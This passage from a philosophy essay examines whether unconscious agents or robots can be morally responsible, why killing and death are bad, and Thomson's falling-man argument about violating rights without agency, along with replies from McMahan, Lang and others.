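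Bernáth considers three ways out. The first is to support all the premises with science, but no experiment could show that we ought to hold people responsible only when it is useful. Another is to claim that the second and fourth premises have better moral support than the conviction about consciousness. Bernáth thinks their support is worse, because when we ask whether someone is responsible for a death, we ask what happened before and during it, not what good blaming him would do. That seems right, because a man who didn't commit the poisoning isn't responsible for it, even if blaming him might deter other poisoners.

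The most promising defence is that we should trust our moral convictions until science refutes them, and that it has refuted only the one about consciousness. This defence requires very strong scientific evidence, and Bernáth argues that the evidence isn't that strong. Serious philosophers still defend the view that experiences have effects. Also, if we should deny that feelings do anything because physics gives them no role, we should equally deny that they exist, because physics doesn't include them at all. Hage could answer that we know from our own case that feelings exist. But if that sort of evidence counts, then anyone who has hit a finger with a hammer also has evidence that the pain made them pull their hand back.

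A determined defender might accept that there are no feelings. Bernáth replies that it would then be hard to make sense of good and bad results, because most people who judge actions by their results care about pleasure and suffering, or at least about whether people find it satisfying to get what they want.

Another problem with the first premise is that feelings could matter morally even if they caused nothing. If pain had no effects, torture would still be wrong, because it would still hurt. So Hage needs a further argument to show that if feelings cause nothing, they make no difference to responsibility.

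Bernáth doubts the third premise too. Holding machines responsible would change morality in ways nobody can predict, and philosophers can't even agree on whether holding *people* responsible does more good than harm. He suggests that those who think machines can be responsible try an approach based on Strawson instead. If moral practice determines who is responsible, and people came to blame machines spontaneously, then machines would be responsible. He isn't sure this would work, because it may be impossible to sincerely blame something without taking it to be conscious.

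His main objection doesn't affect Semler's argument. She thinks that feelings do a great deal to make human beings behave well, and argues only that another kind of being could behave well by other means. She doesn't claim that experience has no effects, or that we may call something responsible because it is useful to do so.

### Agents that nobody can wrong

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, explore the possibility of a moral agent that feels nothing and so might not be a moral patient. They contrast an ordinary toaster, which has a warning light because its designer wanted to prevent burns, with an imaginary one that switches on its light because it has worked out that it ought to warn people. The second toaster would be deliberating morally in a way, but it can do so little that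 it would be odd to call it a moral agent. An unconscious system might be a moral agent of a limited sort if it could pick out what matters morally in many unfamiliar situations, weigh conflicting principles and decide. They think the most promising design for such a system would combine explicit moral principles with learning from examples.

Formosa and colleagues then argue that such a system, being unconscious, would not be a moral patient, because a moral patient must be able to register consciously whether its interests are going well or badly. It needn't feel pleasure or pain. An idealised Vulcan from *Star Trek*, which is conscious but never enjoys or minds anything, could still be aware that someone had frustrated its plans. They say they are exploring what would follow if moral agency didn't require consciousness, not arguing that it doesn't. They also think that the AI systems of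 their day lacked even basic agency.

Floridi and Sanders dismissed the idea of an agent that isn't a patient as "utterly unrealistic", on the ground that nothing could ever affect such a being. But this confuses being physically affected with being made worse off. Someone could smash the zombie with a poker, but if Formosa and colleagues are right, nothing anyone does can make things go worse for it.

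Not everyone agrees that moral patients must be conscious. *Artificial Persons* (2026) mentions Semler alongside several philosophers who think an AI system could have well-being, moral standing or rights without consciousness. One of them, Ladak, thinks complex enough preferences and goals could give a system moral standing whether or not it feels anything, and the zombie has both. Semler leaves the question open in her article, but in a later paper, *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, she counts a difference in moral status among the ways unconscious moral agents would be unlike us.

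### A killing by an agent that feels nothing

Semler ends her discussion of understanding with a zombie that has harmed someone. It knows that what it did was wrong, can explain why, and offers the victim compensation. She sees no good reason not to hold it responsible. The zombie in the hut is in the same position, apart from the compensation. If Semler is right, it murdered the woman, because it planned the killing, knew what death would take from her, and could have acted otherwise if it had given her life more weight than her money.

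The zombie might still be less guilty than a human poisoner. Semler allows that an unfeeling agent may understand less well what makes an act wrong, and we often blame people less when they only partly understood what they were doing. But it would be strange to blame the zombie much less, because it understood all the facts that would have stopped a decent person.

Her friends could accuse the zombie, demand an explanation and have it locked up without being mistaken, but they couldn't make it feel sorry. Semler accepts that some of our practices would be out of place with such an agent, such as praising it to make it happy. The same must be true of punishing it to make it suffer.

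The security robot is a harder case because we don't know how many of the four capacities it has. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can also be responsible for them. She argues that existing AI systems are neither, since they have no beliefs or intentions and so can't act in the relevant sense. A more advanced robot might be only the first kind of agent. In that case, if its engineers had taken every care and it struck the woman anyway, it would have acted wrongly, but nobody would be responsible for her death.

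## The view that killing is bad because of what the victim loses

The woman in the hut has lost the rest of her life, whether or not anyone is responsible for her death. Several philosophers think this loss is what makes death bad, and some think it is also what makes killing wrong. They focus on the victim and hardly mention the cause of death, which raises the question of whether their accounts imply that being murdered is any worse than being killed by a falling boulder.

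### What death takes away

Nagel (1970) argues in *Death* that death is bad for the person who dies because of the life it takes away, not because of the state of being dead, which doesn't feel like anything. This is the deprivation account, and Kaldewaij's view of animals is a version of it. Nagel doesn't count mere biological survival as a good. He thinks almost everyone would be indifferent between dying immediately and immediately falling into a coma, then dying twenty years later without waking up.

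Followers of Epicurus object that nobody suffers this loss. While the woman is alive, she hasn't died, and once she is dead, there is nobody left to be badly off. Nagel replies that people can suffer misfortunes they never feel. A man whose friends secretly betray him is unlucky even if he never finds out. Similarly, a brain injury might leave an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented baby. He wouldn't mind, and a real baby in the same state wouldn't be unlucky, but we would pity him because of the person he was and could still have been. An Epicurean can point out that the injured man still exists, but the example still shows that a loss can be terrible for someone who can no longer regret it.

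Lucretius added that nobody minds not having existed before birth, so nobody should mind not existing after death. Nagel answers that the woman could have gone on living after 40, but she couldn't have been born much earlier, because anyone born then would have been someone else. He admits in a footnote that this doesn't fully satisfy him, and borrows a fantasy from Robert Nozick in which people grow from spores that could have hatched thousands of years sooner. Those people would have missed a great deal of life by being born late, but they wouldn't feel about it as many of us feel about death. So the deprivation account may leave out something about the prospect of permanent nothingness, but whatever it leaves out applies equally to being killed by a boulder and being killed by a poisoner.

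### From the victim's loss to the wrong of killing

Marquis (1989), in *Why Abortion is Immoral*, uses much the same loss to explain why killing is wrong. The victim loses all the experiences, activities, projects and enjoyments that would have made up her future. Marquis reaches this explanation by ruling out two others. Killing can't be wrong because it brutalises the killer, he argues, since it does so only because it is already a dreadful thing to do. Nor can it be wrong mainly because friends grieve, since it is also wrong to kill a hermit.

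A rival explanation is that killing is bad because it frustrates the victim's desire to live. Marquis objects that it is also wrong to kill people who are asleep or who no longer want to live. The first example is weak, because people keep their desires while they sleep, just as they keep their beliefs while thinking about something else. The second example is better. Marquis also argues that we want to live because life is good. If life were good only because we wanted it, removing that desire would make an early death harmless.

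Marquis claims that the loss of a valuable future is enough to make a killing seriously wrong unless there is a very strong justification for it. He leaves open whether killing can be wrong for other reasons. Since a typical fetus has such a future too, he concludes that abortion is almost always seriously wrong. Someone who accepts his starting point but rejects his conclusion has to explain why the fetus loses less than an adult does.

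In *Death, Killing, and War*, McMahan explains this by agreeing that death takes away future good, but adding that a victim can be more or less closely connected to that future. He relies on an argument by Derek Parfit. Suppose surgeons transplant the two halves of a man's brain into the bodies of his two identical brothers. If only one half had survived, he would have been the person who woke up with it. But he can't be both of the people who wake up, and there is no reason to pick one, so Parfit concludes that he is neither. It would still be reasonable for him to care about what happens to each of them as if it were going to happen to him. So what matters when we look ahead is the continuity of a mind and of the brain that supports it, rather than strictly being the same person, and this continuity comes in degrees.

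A newborn has almost no memories, beliefs or plans to carry forward, so McMahan heavily discounts its loss. *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019) contrasts this view with Marquis's by noting that an early embryo has no psychology at all, so on McMahan's account its death does it no harm.

### Losing every ability

In *What makes killing wrong?*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller give a fourth account. They describe a robber who shoots his victim in the head so that she can't testify against him, and argue that this is wrong because it takes away all her remaining abilities, not because it ends her life or her consciousness.

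Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller describe a case in which a bullet leaves Betty alive and conscious, but permanently unable to control her body, thoughts or experiences. Colours and shapes come and go at random, and she neither enjoys nor minds any of it. They think she would be no worse off unconscious or dead. If so, death adds nothing bad to the loss of every ability. They therefore accept that surgeons may take vital organs from patients who are still alive but have permanently lost every ability, because such patients have nothing left to lose.

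They also argue that rival explanations depend on harm. If Abe's intention makes the shooting wrong, it is because he intended to harm her, and if he violated one of her rights, it was a right against harm.

The example of Betty works only because it removes nearly everything good about being conscious. Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller concede that if Betty felt pleasure, it could be wrong to kill her even though she could do nothing. They also list feeling among the abilities that make killing a person or an animal worse than pulling up a weed. Betty's seeing colours doesn't count as an ability, because she can't control it. So the example shows at most that one useless kind of consciousness has no value. Nagel might not accept even that, since he thinks experience itself is worth having, beyond the particular good things in it.

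### The same forty years

Suppose the woman is 40 and would otherwise have lived to 80, and for simplicity that each year of her life is worth 1. John Broome, whom McMahan quotes, measures the badness of a death by subtracting the value of the life a person had from the value of the longer life she would have had. The woman therefore loses 80 minus 40, or 40, whether a murderer, a boulder or a robot killed her.

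McMahan's discount for a weak connection to one's future self reduces her loss equally in all three cases. He gives no figures, but if her connection averages 0.9, where 1 is perfect, her loss is 40 × 0.9, or 36. A newborn who would have lived to 80 loses twice as many years, but with a connection of 0.1, its discounted loss is only 8.

| Account | What it measures | Her loss by murder, boulder or robot | What it leaves out |
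|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel | The good life that death prevents | 40 | Whether anyone acted wrongly |
| Marquis | The value of her future | 40 | What separates a killer from a boulder |
| McMahan | The same future, discounted for weak connection | 36 | Respect for her, which he treats separately |
| Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller | Abilities | All of them | How to weigh future abilities against present ones |

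On the simple count, earlier deaths are also worse, since she would have lost 60 years by dying at 20. *The Severity of Death* similarly suggests that death is likely to be worse at 40 than at 80 and worse still at 20, though it cautions that age isn't the only factor.

The cause of death can still indirectly affect how much the victim loses. If the poisoner had failed, he might have tried again a week later and succeeded. The poison would then have deprived her of only a week of life, while the boulder would have deprived her of forty years. To avoid the absurd conclusion that the most determined murderers do the least harm, a defender of the account should compare her death with a life in which nobody was trying to kill her. The simple formula doesn't make this comparison.

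A murder can involve misfortunes besides the loss of life. If a woman's friend poisons her, he also betrays her, and Nagel counts betrayal as bad for a person even when she never learns of it. A boulder that kills her doesn't betray her, so her life may go worse in one respect if a friend murders her, although she loses the same number of years.

### Why it matters that the victim was conscious

The boulder crushed both the hut and the woman, but people pity only the woman, because nothing was ever good or bad for the hut. One explanation is that only a being with feelings can be a victim. *Consciousness and Morality* (Shepherd and Levy, 2020) describes Jeff Sebo's version of this view, in which a sentient being has interests, so others can harm it, and moral agents therefore have a duty not to harm it without a good enough reason.

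Shepherd and Levy ask why feeling should matter so much, and suggest that some experiences may be good or bad in themselves. This explains well why it is wrong to hurt someone, but it explains why it is wrong to kill her painlessly only if we also count the experiences she would have had, as Nagel and Marquis do. The woman didn't have to be conscious when the boulder landed, as long as she would otherwise have woken up.

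People's reactions to severe brain injury seem to support the view that consciousness matters. Some patients come out of a coma but respond to nothing, and people often think these patients have little interest in staying alive. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues asked such patients to imagine playing tennis and visiting the rooms of their homes. One patient's brain scans looked just like those of healthy volunteers. A later patient used the same method to answer yes-or-no questions. Shepherd and Levy report that many people took these findings to mean that such patients had a higher moral status than anyone had thought.

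However, a patient who imagines tennis on request can also understand, remember and follow an instruction. If she is conscious, she probably has access consciousness and some abilities as well as experience. So we can't tell from the public reaction which of these mattered to people.

Levy thinks access consciousness gives a being a serious interest in living. To have that interest, a being must be able to think of itself as lasting through time, make plans and care how its life goes, all of which require information to be available for reasoning. He allows that phenomenal consciousness may give a being an interest in pleasant experiences, but he doesn't think it gives a being an interest in having a life. Kammerer, in *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, defends the broader claim that phenomenal consciousness probably has no special moral significance.

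If Levy is right, the zombie in the hut has a serious interest in staying alive, because it makes plans and reasons about its future. Killing it could be about as bad as killing the woman. A harder case for him is a drug that turns the woman herself into a zombie at 40. She keeps her job, her friends and her plans, and dies at 80, but nothing feels like anything to her after the first dose. On Levy's account, she has lost her pleasant experiences but kept the life she had an interest in. Many people would think she had lost most of what she would have lost by dying at 40. Levy could answer that they are picturing her as dazed or asleep, when to an observer she would seem as alert as ever. That may explain part of the reaction, but probably not all of it, because it is hard to see why she should look forward to those forty years.

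### Equally bad and equally wrong

Even if the woman's death is equally bad whatever caused it, it doesn't follow that it is equally wrong. How bad it is depends on how much she lost, but only what an agent does can be right or wrong.

Badness and wrongness also vary separately. The nurse who picked up the wrong vial took as much life from her patient as a poisoner would have, but if the mix-up wasn't her fault, she did nothing nearly as wrong. If Abe shoots at Betty and misses, she may lose nothing, but he has still done something terrible. Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller can say that his act was wrong because he intended harm. But then its wrongness doesn't depend on actual loss, and we need to know what was going on in Abe's mind as well as what happened to Betty.

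McMahan gives another reason to separate the wrongness of killing from the harm to the victim. Most harmful acts are more wrong when they do more harm, so stealing $5,000 is worse than stealing $5. If killing worked the same way, it would be worse to kill a 30-year-old than a 40-year-old, and worse to kill a cheerful person than a gloomy one. McMahan finds this hard to accept. He proposes that killing a person is wrong because it fails to respect her, and that everyone above some threshold of mental capacity has equal worth. Below the threshold, as with animals and newborns, the wrongness depends mainly on the harm.

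He admits that our intuitions become less reliable when the victim had very little time left. Still, his proposal distinguishes a poisoner, who can fail to respect the woman, from a boulder, which can't respect or disrespect anyone. The victim's loss can't explain this difference by itself. The proposal leaves open whether a robot could violate her rights.

If Epicurus was right, the woman's death wasn't bad for her, whatever caused it. Burkhardt (2019), in *Epicureanism and the Wrongness of Killing*, argues that even an Epicurean should admit that this view of death could be mistaken. If it is, killing people harms them, and that possibility gives us a reason, based on their interests, not to kill them. So a poisoner might act wrongly by taking that risk, even if the death was harmless.

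### Stopping a murder or stopping a boulder

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can explain our special concern about murder without appealing to respect. According to an answer on AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer the public's questions, a life cut short is the same loss whether a murderer, an accident or a disease causes it. We make murder a crime because laws may deter murderers but can't deter diseases. A consequentialist would likewise respond to the robot with whatever makes another death less likely, such as repairing it or fining its makers.

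Suppose a ranger has time for only one rescue. She can stop a man from poisoning one guest, or pull another guest out of the path of a boulder. Both guests are 40 and would otherwise live to 80. The poisoner might kill again, and catching him might deter others, so a consequentialist will usually tell the ranger to stop him. But if the poisoner is certain to die of a heart attack that evening, and nobody will ever learn what he did, the consequentialist has no reason to prefer either rescue, because each saves forty years of life.

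Some people would still want her to stop the murder. Duus-Otterström and Page (2023), in *Defeating Wrongdoing*, defend a closely related view, that victims of unjust harm should take priority over victims of bad luck. They reject three arguments for it:

- that victims of injustice suffer more
- that giving them priority would prevent injustice in future
- that it would be good for the wrongdoers

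They accept a fourth, that helping victims of injustice serves corrective justice, which is valuable apart from its benefit to any particular person. They grant that other considerations, such as the extent of the harm, can outweigh this priority.

The argument is most convincing once the wrong has begun. If one guest has swallowed poison and a rock has hit another, treating the poisoned guest also helps to undo what the poisoner did. Before the poisoner acts, there is no injustice to correct, though it would be odd to care about repairing injustice and not about preventing it.

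The best argument against giving murders priority is that both guests have the same amount at stake, and neither has done anything to weaken her claim to a rescue. The ranger's only justification for leaving one of them under the boulder would be a fact about what threatened the other. Giving murders extra weight can also lead to more deaths. If preventing one murder counted as much as preventing one and a half accidental deaths, the ranger should stop three murders rather than four fatal accidents, and one more person would die. A defender could avoid this by using the extra weight only to break ties, which seems the most plausible version of the view.

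Someone can think murder is especially wrong without giving extra weight to preventing it. If we had to minimize the number of murders, it might be right to commit one murder to prevent two. Most people who think murder is especially wrong would refuse to do this. They can say that the rule against murder limits what each of us may do but doesn't require us to reduce the total number of murders.

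The priority would be especially hard to apply if the second guest were in the path of the robot instead of the boulder. Whether she was about to suffer an injustice would depend on how careful the robot's engineers had been, and the ranger would have to find that out before deciding whom to save.

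## Whether a wrong needs a wrongdoer

The ranger had to ask about the robot's engineers because we assumed that a guest in the robot's path would suffer an injustice only if somebody had been careless. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson rejected this kind of assumption. She argued that one person can violate another's rights without doing anything, just by falling on her. If she is right, the woman in the hut may have suffered a wrong even if nobody acted wrongly.

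### The falling man

The man who comes through the roof of the hut is based on a case in Thomson's *Self-Defense* (1991). You are sunbathing on your deck below a cliff when a villain pushes a fat man off the top. If he lands on you, he will survive and you will die. You have just enough time to move your awning, which would send him past the deck to his death on the road below. Thomson thinks moving it would be permissible, rather than wrong but forgivable.

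Thomson compares the falling man with two drivers. Each chases you round a meadow in a truck, and you can stop him only with an anti-tank gun you are carrying. The first driver hates you. The second is an innocent man to whom a villain has given a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Thomson thinks you may blow up either truck, and she looks for one explanation that covers both drivers and the falling man.

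It isn't enough that each of them will otherwise kill you. Once you aim the gun, you will kill the driver who hates you unless he kills you first, but he still may not shoot you and call it self-defence. Thomson's explanation is that the drivers and the falling man would violate your right not to be killed, and so lack a right that you not kill them. Her argument about agency then runs roughly as follows:

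1. You may kill the falling man to save yourself.
2. You may do so because he would otherwise violate your right not to be killed.
3. He exercises no agency, since he is only falling.
4. So a person can violate a right without exercising agency.

Thomson supports the second premise with the case of the drugged driver. He has no right to run you over, so you have a right that he not do it. If he kills you, he has a perfect excuse, but he still violates that right. Violating a right therefore doesn't require fault, and she thinks it doesn't require agency either. She also mentions Frances Kamm's observation that if the falling man could steer, he would have to sacrifice more to avoid landing on you than a bystander would to stop him. That is what we would expect if landing on you violated your right. But a man who can steer has some control, so the observation is weaker evidence about a man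 who has none.

Some people think that only an agent can violate a right. Thomson predicts that they will also think it wrong, though excusable, to move the awning, and she says this would confirm her explanation of self-defence. It would support her second premise, but it gives her no reply to someone who rejects the first.

### The boulder and tiger objection

McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, reports the main objection to Thomson's conclusion. On her own theory, a right is a moral constraint on what others may do. A falling boulder or a charging tiger can't violate a right, because morality can't constrain it. Morality can constrain a person only in what he does as a responsible agent, and the falling man isn't doing anything. The villain is using the man's body as a missile, and like the boulder, the man can't comply with a constraint as he falls.

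The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) lists several philosophers who think that Thomson's reasoning about the drugged driver would also apply to stones. A stone has no right to kill you. If lacking that right gave it a duty not to kill you, a stone that fell on you and killed you would breach that duty.

If someone has no right to kill a woman, we can usually infer that he would violate her rights by killing her. Lang (2017), in *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?*, shows that this inference fails for a stone. A stone has no right to kill anyone, but only because it can't have a right to do anything.

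McMahan adds that the objection doesn't refute Thomson's general theory of self-defence. It shows only that the theory doesn't allow you to kill the falling man. So there are three attractive claims that can't all be true:

- You may kill the falling man.
- You may kill a person to save one life only if he would otherwise violate a right.
- Only someone who is exercising agency can violate a right.

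Thomson gives up the claim about agency. McMahan and Michael Otsuka say you may not kill the falling man, but Lang thinks you may, whether or not he would violate your rights.

### Why you might have to let him fall

*Nonresponsible Killers* (McMahan, 2018) sets out an argument that McMahan and Otsuka published independently in 1994. Its premises are that killing an innocent bystander to save one other person is normally wrong, and that bystanders do not differ in any morally important way from nonresponsible threats, meaning people who endanger you without being in any way responsible for it. The conclusion is that killing a nonresponsible threat to save one person is also normally wrong.

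The argument is more plausible if responsibility matters more than who is about to kill whom. In *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker*, McMahan (1994) imagines two miners trapped underground. Rescue is five hours away, and the air will last three hours if both men keep breathing. One of them caused the collapse in order to kill the other, and he has a tank with two more hours of oxygen. He is no longer attacking anyone, yet it seems that the innocent miner may take the tank, even though the guilty one will then die. The falling man, by contrast, is about to crush you but is no more responsible for your danger than a passer-by.

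McMahan thinks it can be permissible to kill someone in self-defense even if that person isn't at fault. Suppose a careful driver's well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian is permitted to kill the driver to save herself, because the driver chose to drive knowing that driving carries a small risk of killing someone. A man who goes on a picnic and ends up falling toward someone takes no comparable risk.

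McMahan acknowledges that most people think you may kill the falling man. His conclusion is even harder to accept in the case that opens *Nonresponsible Killers*. A boy of around twelve is about to shoot a soldier who is fighting in a just war. The boy's captors abducted him, brutalised him, lied to him and drugged him, so he isn't responsible for what he is doing. If McMahan is right, the soldier normally may not kill the boy to save only himself.

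Helen Frowe rejects the premise that bystanders and nonresponsible threats are alike. She argues that killing a bystander to save yourself means using him, for example as a shield, whereas killing the falling man only removes a danger. McMahan replies with a version of one of Thomson's cases, in which you can escape a murderer only by crossing a narrow, wobbly bridge where a hiker is standing. Shaking her off wouldn't be using her, because you would have been better off if she had never been there, but it still seems wrong.

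Obstructors are a problem for Thomson too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is plausible that you may harm someone who maliciously blocks your way out of a fire. If he violates your rights by standing there, and violating rights takes no agency, then someone who blocks your way innocently violates them too. But Thomson thinks you may not knock an innocent person off a bridge to escape. She can't easily say that malice makes the difference, because she holds that an attacker's fault is irrelevant to whether you may kill him to save your own life.

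The bridge is a good counterexample to Frowe's explanation, but it doesn't prove that the hiker and the falling man are alike. If you stay where you are, the murderer will kill you, not the hiker, whereas the falling man will kill you himself. Many people will think this difference matters even though neither the hiker nor the falling man chose to be there. McMahan can fairly ask why it should, and Thomson's answer depends on the claim about rights that McMahan rejects.

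### The best defence of Thomson

Thomson could say that only moral agents can violate rights, but that they can do so even when they aren't exercising agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a defence of this kind. The falling man, unlike a stone, is the sort of being that has duties, and people can fail in a duty without exercising agency. If I promise to meet you for lunch and forget, I have failed in my duty to you, although I didn't choose to forget. A tenant who is in a coma on the first of the month still owes the rent.

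This answers the point about boulders, but it is less convincing about the falling man. The forgetful friend could have written the lunch down, and the tenant agreed to pay rent before he fell ill. The falling man never had a chance to do anything about his fall. Thomson could reply that your right not to be killed doesn't depend on what anyone has agreed to. That is true, but it doesn't show that a helpless person can breach that right.

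Someone who wrongs another person usually owes her an apology or compensation, even if he has a good excuse. Suppose a gust of wind blew the man off the cliff, and he killed you and survived. He would probably feel terrible, but few people would say he owed your family damages. So the defence makes Thomson's view coherent without giving much independent reason to believe it. Lang considers a similar defence and expects it to end in stalemate.

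Jonathan Quong holds that people lose their protection against defensive harm when they treat others as having no rights, which would leave the falling man protected. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Clark argued in 2026 that the best account of treating someone that way supports Thomson.

### Killing someone who would not wrong you

Lang tries to justify killing the falling man without deciding whether the man would violate anyone's rights. In Lang's version, which comes from Robert Nozick, a woman with a ray gun is trapped at the bottom of a well, and an unconscious man is falling towards her. He will live if he lands on her, and she will die unless she vaporises him.

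McMahan says the man's fall is neither permissible nor impermissible, because the man isn't acting. He concludes that the woman may not defend herself, since nobody is doing anything impermissible to her. Lang replies that a rolling stone isn't doing anything impermissible either, and we may certainly destroy one to save ourselves. So the right to defend oneself doesn't always depend on an impermissible threat. Lang thinks it is enough that the man has no permission to kill the woman, and that she has done nothing to lose her protection against being killed.

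The obvious difference is that the man has rights and the stone doesn't. Lang answers that the woman has the same moral standing as the man, and one of them is going to be killed, so we need something else to decide between them. McMahan suggests that it is better to let someone die than to kill. But the man will kill the woman if she does nothing, so Lang says the choice is between two killings. McMahan could point out that only the woman would be responsible for the killing she carried out. Lang thinks this counts against her only if killing the man is wrong, which is what McMahan set out to prove.

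Lang has a harder time explaining why the woman may not kill a bystander to save herself. He says a bystander doesn't threaten her, and so isn't liable even in the broad sense in which the falling man is. That verdict is right, but it comes close to restating what he needs to explain. Still, if Lang is right that she may kill the falling man whether or not he would wrong her, Thomson can't use that permission to show that he would.

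### A killer that has no rights to lose

Killing the falling man in self-defence is puzzling because he ordinarily has a right not to be killed. If you may kill him, we have to explain why that right doesn't forbid it. Thomson's explanation is that he is about to violate your right not to be killed.

A ranger may blow up a boulder whether or not it is rolling towards anyone, because the boulder has no rights. The landowner might object, but she would be complaining about damage to her own property. So the fact that you may destroy a boulder doesn't show that it would wrong you if it hit you.

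This also applies to the robot and the zombie if things that feel nothing have no rights. A guest who smashes the robot just in time doesn't need to show that it was about to violate her rights. Even when the killer is a conscious animal, permission to kill it may not depend on whether it wrongs anyone. Lang notes that Otsuka lets people defend themselves against a grizzly bear largely because he thinks a bear has a lower moral status than a person.

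The best defence of Thomson restricts duties to moral agents, so it doesn't support the claim that the boulder wrongs the woman. It matters more in the case of the sleepwalker, who is a moral agent when awake. If Thomson is right, the sleepwalker violated the woman's right when he hit her with the poker, even if he was exercising no agency at the time. McMahan's view implies that he didn't, because it holds that violating a right requires responsible agency.

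Whether the zombie wronged the woman depends on whether it can have duties. If Semler is right that it can, it wronged her on either view, because it planned to smother her and did. If Véliz is right, the zombie, like the tiger, is not a moral agent, and Thomson's point about agency doesn't apply to it.

### Lions, stoats and toddlers

Predators are a useful test because they feel and act but are not moral agents. Keulartz traces the problem they pose for animal rights to David George Ritchie's reply to Henry Salt, an early defender of those rights (*Should the Lion Eat Straw Like the Ox?*, 2016). Ritchie argued that if animals had rights, predators would violate the rights of their prey, and we would have to protect the prey. He thought this was absurd and concluded that animals have no rights.

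Regan held that predators can't violate rights because they aren't moral agents. Rainer Ebert and Tibor Machan argue in *Innocent Threats and the Moral Problem of Carnivorous Animals* (2012) that this creates a dilemma. Suppose a lion is about to kill a child. If Regan is right, the lion doesn't violate the child's rights, but we might violate the lion's rights by hurting it. His theory therefore implies that in some cases we have a duty not to help the victim, which Regan would not accept. If instead animals can violate rights, wild predation is a matter of justice, and humans ought to regulate it. Ebert and Machan suggest either rejecting animal rights or adopting a more libertarian theory.

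Milburn (2015), in *Rabbits, stoats and the predator problem*, describes a libertarian view in which justice doesn't require us to help people whose rights others are violating. On this view, parents and teachers may have special duties to protect a child from a lion, but strangers don't. Milburn objects that it would then be no injustice to watch a lion maul a stranger's child when we could easily have stopped it.

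Milburn defends Regan's answer by looking for a person who is responsible for the victim being in danger. When a wolf kills a deer in a remote forest, nobody violates the deer's rights, just as nobody would if a tree fell on her. If the wolf kills her in a zoo, the keepers who put her in its enclosure have violated her rights. People who let a pet cat hunt are partly responsible for the mice it kills. And if a lion is hunting a child, somebody has probably left the child in danger, so the child has a claim to protection that a wildebeest normally lacks.

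Alasdair Cochrane objects to Regan with the case of a toddler who has found a knife and is about to cut his sleeping father's throat, with no idea what he is doing. The mother surely has to stop him, and Cochrane thinks this is because of the father's rights. Milburn agrees, but says that whoever let the child get the knife violated those rights.

This works less well if the father left the knife out himself. A person can't violate his own rights, so Milburn says the mother's duty would then come from the child's right to a safe home. That seems to give her the wrong reason for grabbing the knife, since the father is the one about to die. A simpler explanation is that she has to save him because he is in mortal danger and she can easily help, whether or not anyone is violating his rights.

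Dale Jamieson's five boulder cases support the simpler explanation. In each case a boulder is rolling towards a walker, and you can save him by shouting. The cases differ only in what set the boulder rolling: a woman's deliberate push, her careless step, her sneeze, a wolf on the hunt, or a landslide. Jamieson asks why we should have a duty to shout in the first case but not in the others. Milburn replies that when no one has violated the walker's rights, those rights neither require you to shout nor forbid it, though you may have other reasons to shout. This is consistent, but in all five cases most people would say they should shout because the boulder is about to kill him.

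If so, a duty to rescue someone is no evidence that he is about to be wronged. We can agree that the mother must grab the knife without accusing the toddler of wrongdoing. Ebert and Machan's worry about the lion's rights remains, since Milburn accepts that those rights give us some reason to hesitate. But nobody thinks that reason is strong enough to justify letting the child die.

### Why wronging takes two parties

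A wrong is a breach of a duty owed to the victim, so it requires someone who owed that duty. This holds whether or not every wrong also violates a right.

The right not to be killed is likewise a right you hold against every other person that they not kill you. A fatal heart attack doesn't violate it, so it isn't a right to stay alive.

Thomson accepts this too. Her argument depends on an idea from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, that if a person isn't free to do something to you, you have a claim against him that he not do it. So on her view even the falling man is the wrongdoer, although he does nothing and isn't to blame.

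In Thomson's original case, a villain pushes a man off a cliff toward you, and the villain also wrongs you by doing so. To test whether a wrong needs an agent, we have to replace the villain with the wind. Thomson says this makes no difference to whether you may move your awning to deflect the man, so on her view he would still violate your right not to be killed. On McMahan's view, nobody would wrong you, even though you would still die.

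*Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion* offers a middle position. It defines an intrusion as someone's failure, without another person's permission, to satisfy the conditions set by her right. If a baby pokes you in the eye, he intrudes on your right, but the intrusion is neither just nor unjust because it doesn't come from an autonomous choice. The same could be true of the falling man. This seems better than calling him a violator, because it recognizes that your right is at stake without accusing him of injustice. But an intruder has to be *someone*, so this position doesn't help with the boulder.

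On a more radical victim-centred view, a death could wrong the victim without any second party, simply by taking what she had a claim to keep. People do call it unjust when a child dies of cancer. They may mean only that the child lost a great deal and did nothing to deserve it, which is true, and which an agent-centred philosopher can accept. If they mean that something breached a duty to the child, they need to say whose duty it was, since a tumour couldn't have complied with one.

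### Acting wrongly without wronging anyone

Thomson assumes that people are liable to defensive harm only if they would otherwise wrong someone. *In defense of no one* (Bowen and Goodrich, 2025) argues instead that liability requires only that a person would act impermissibly, all things considered, and that people can do this without wronging anybody.

Bowen and Goodrich give the example of Alma, who can conserve resources or deplete them. If she depletes them, people will be slightly better off for a century, but those living several centuries later will be much worse off than the people who would have lived then if she had conserved. Her choice also affects who is born. The later people will have lives worth living and would never have existed if she had conserved, so it is hard to say that she has harmed or wronged any of them. Suppose she ought to conserve but is about to deplete the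 resources. Bowen and Goodrich think we could harm her to some degree to stop her, without wronging her.

There are two reasons to doubt that harming Alma is justified only as the lesser evil, like diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one. We wrong the one person on the side track and may owe him or his family compensation, but Bowen and Goodrich think we would owe Alma nothing. They also imagine that we could stop her by harming Bea, an uninvolved person, to the same extent. If harming Alma were only the lesser evil, we would have no reason to choose her over Bea, but it seems obvious that we should.

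In another of their cases, a man who used to have migraines agrees to be killed so that a stranger can avoid ten hours of one. They argue that the killer doesn't wrong him, because he has consented. But his life is worth far more than ten hours of relief, so the killing is impermissible, and someone could use limited force to prevent it. This case is less convincing than Alma's, because many people will doubt that anyone can validly consent to die for so little.

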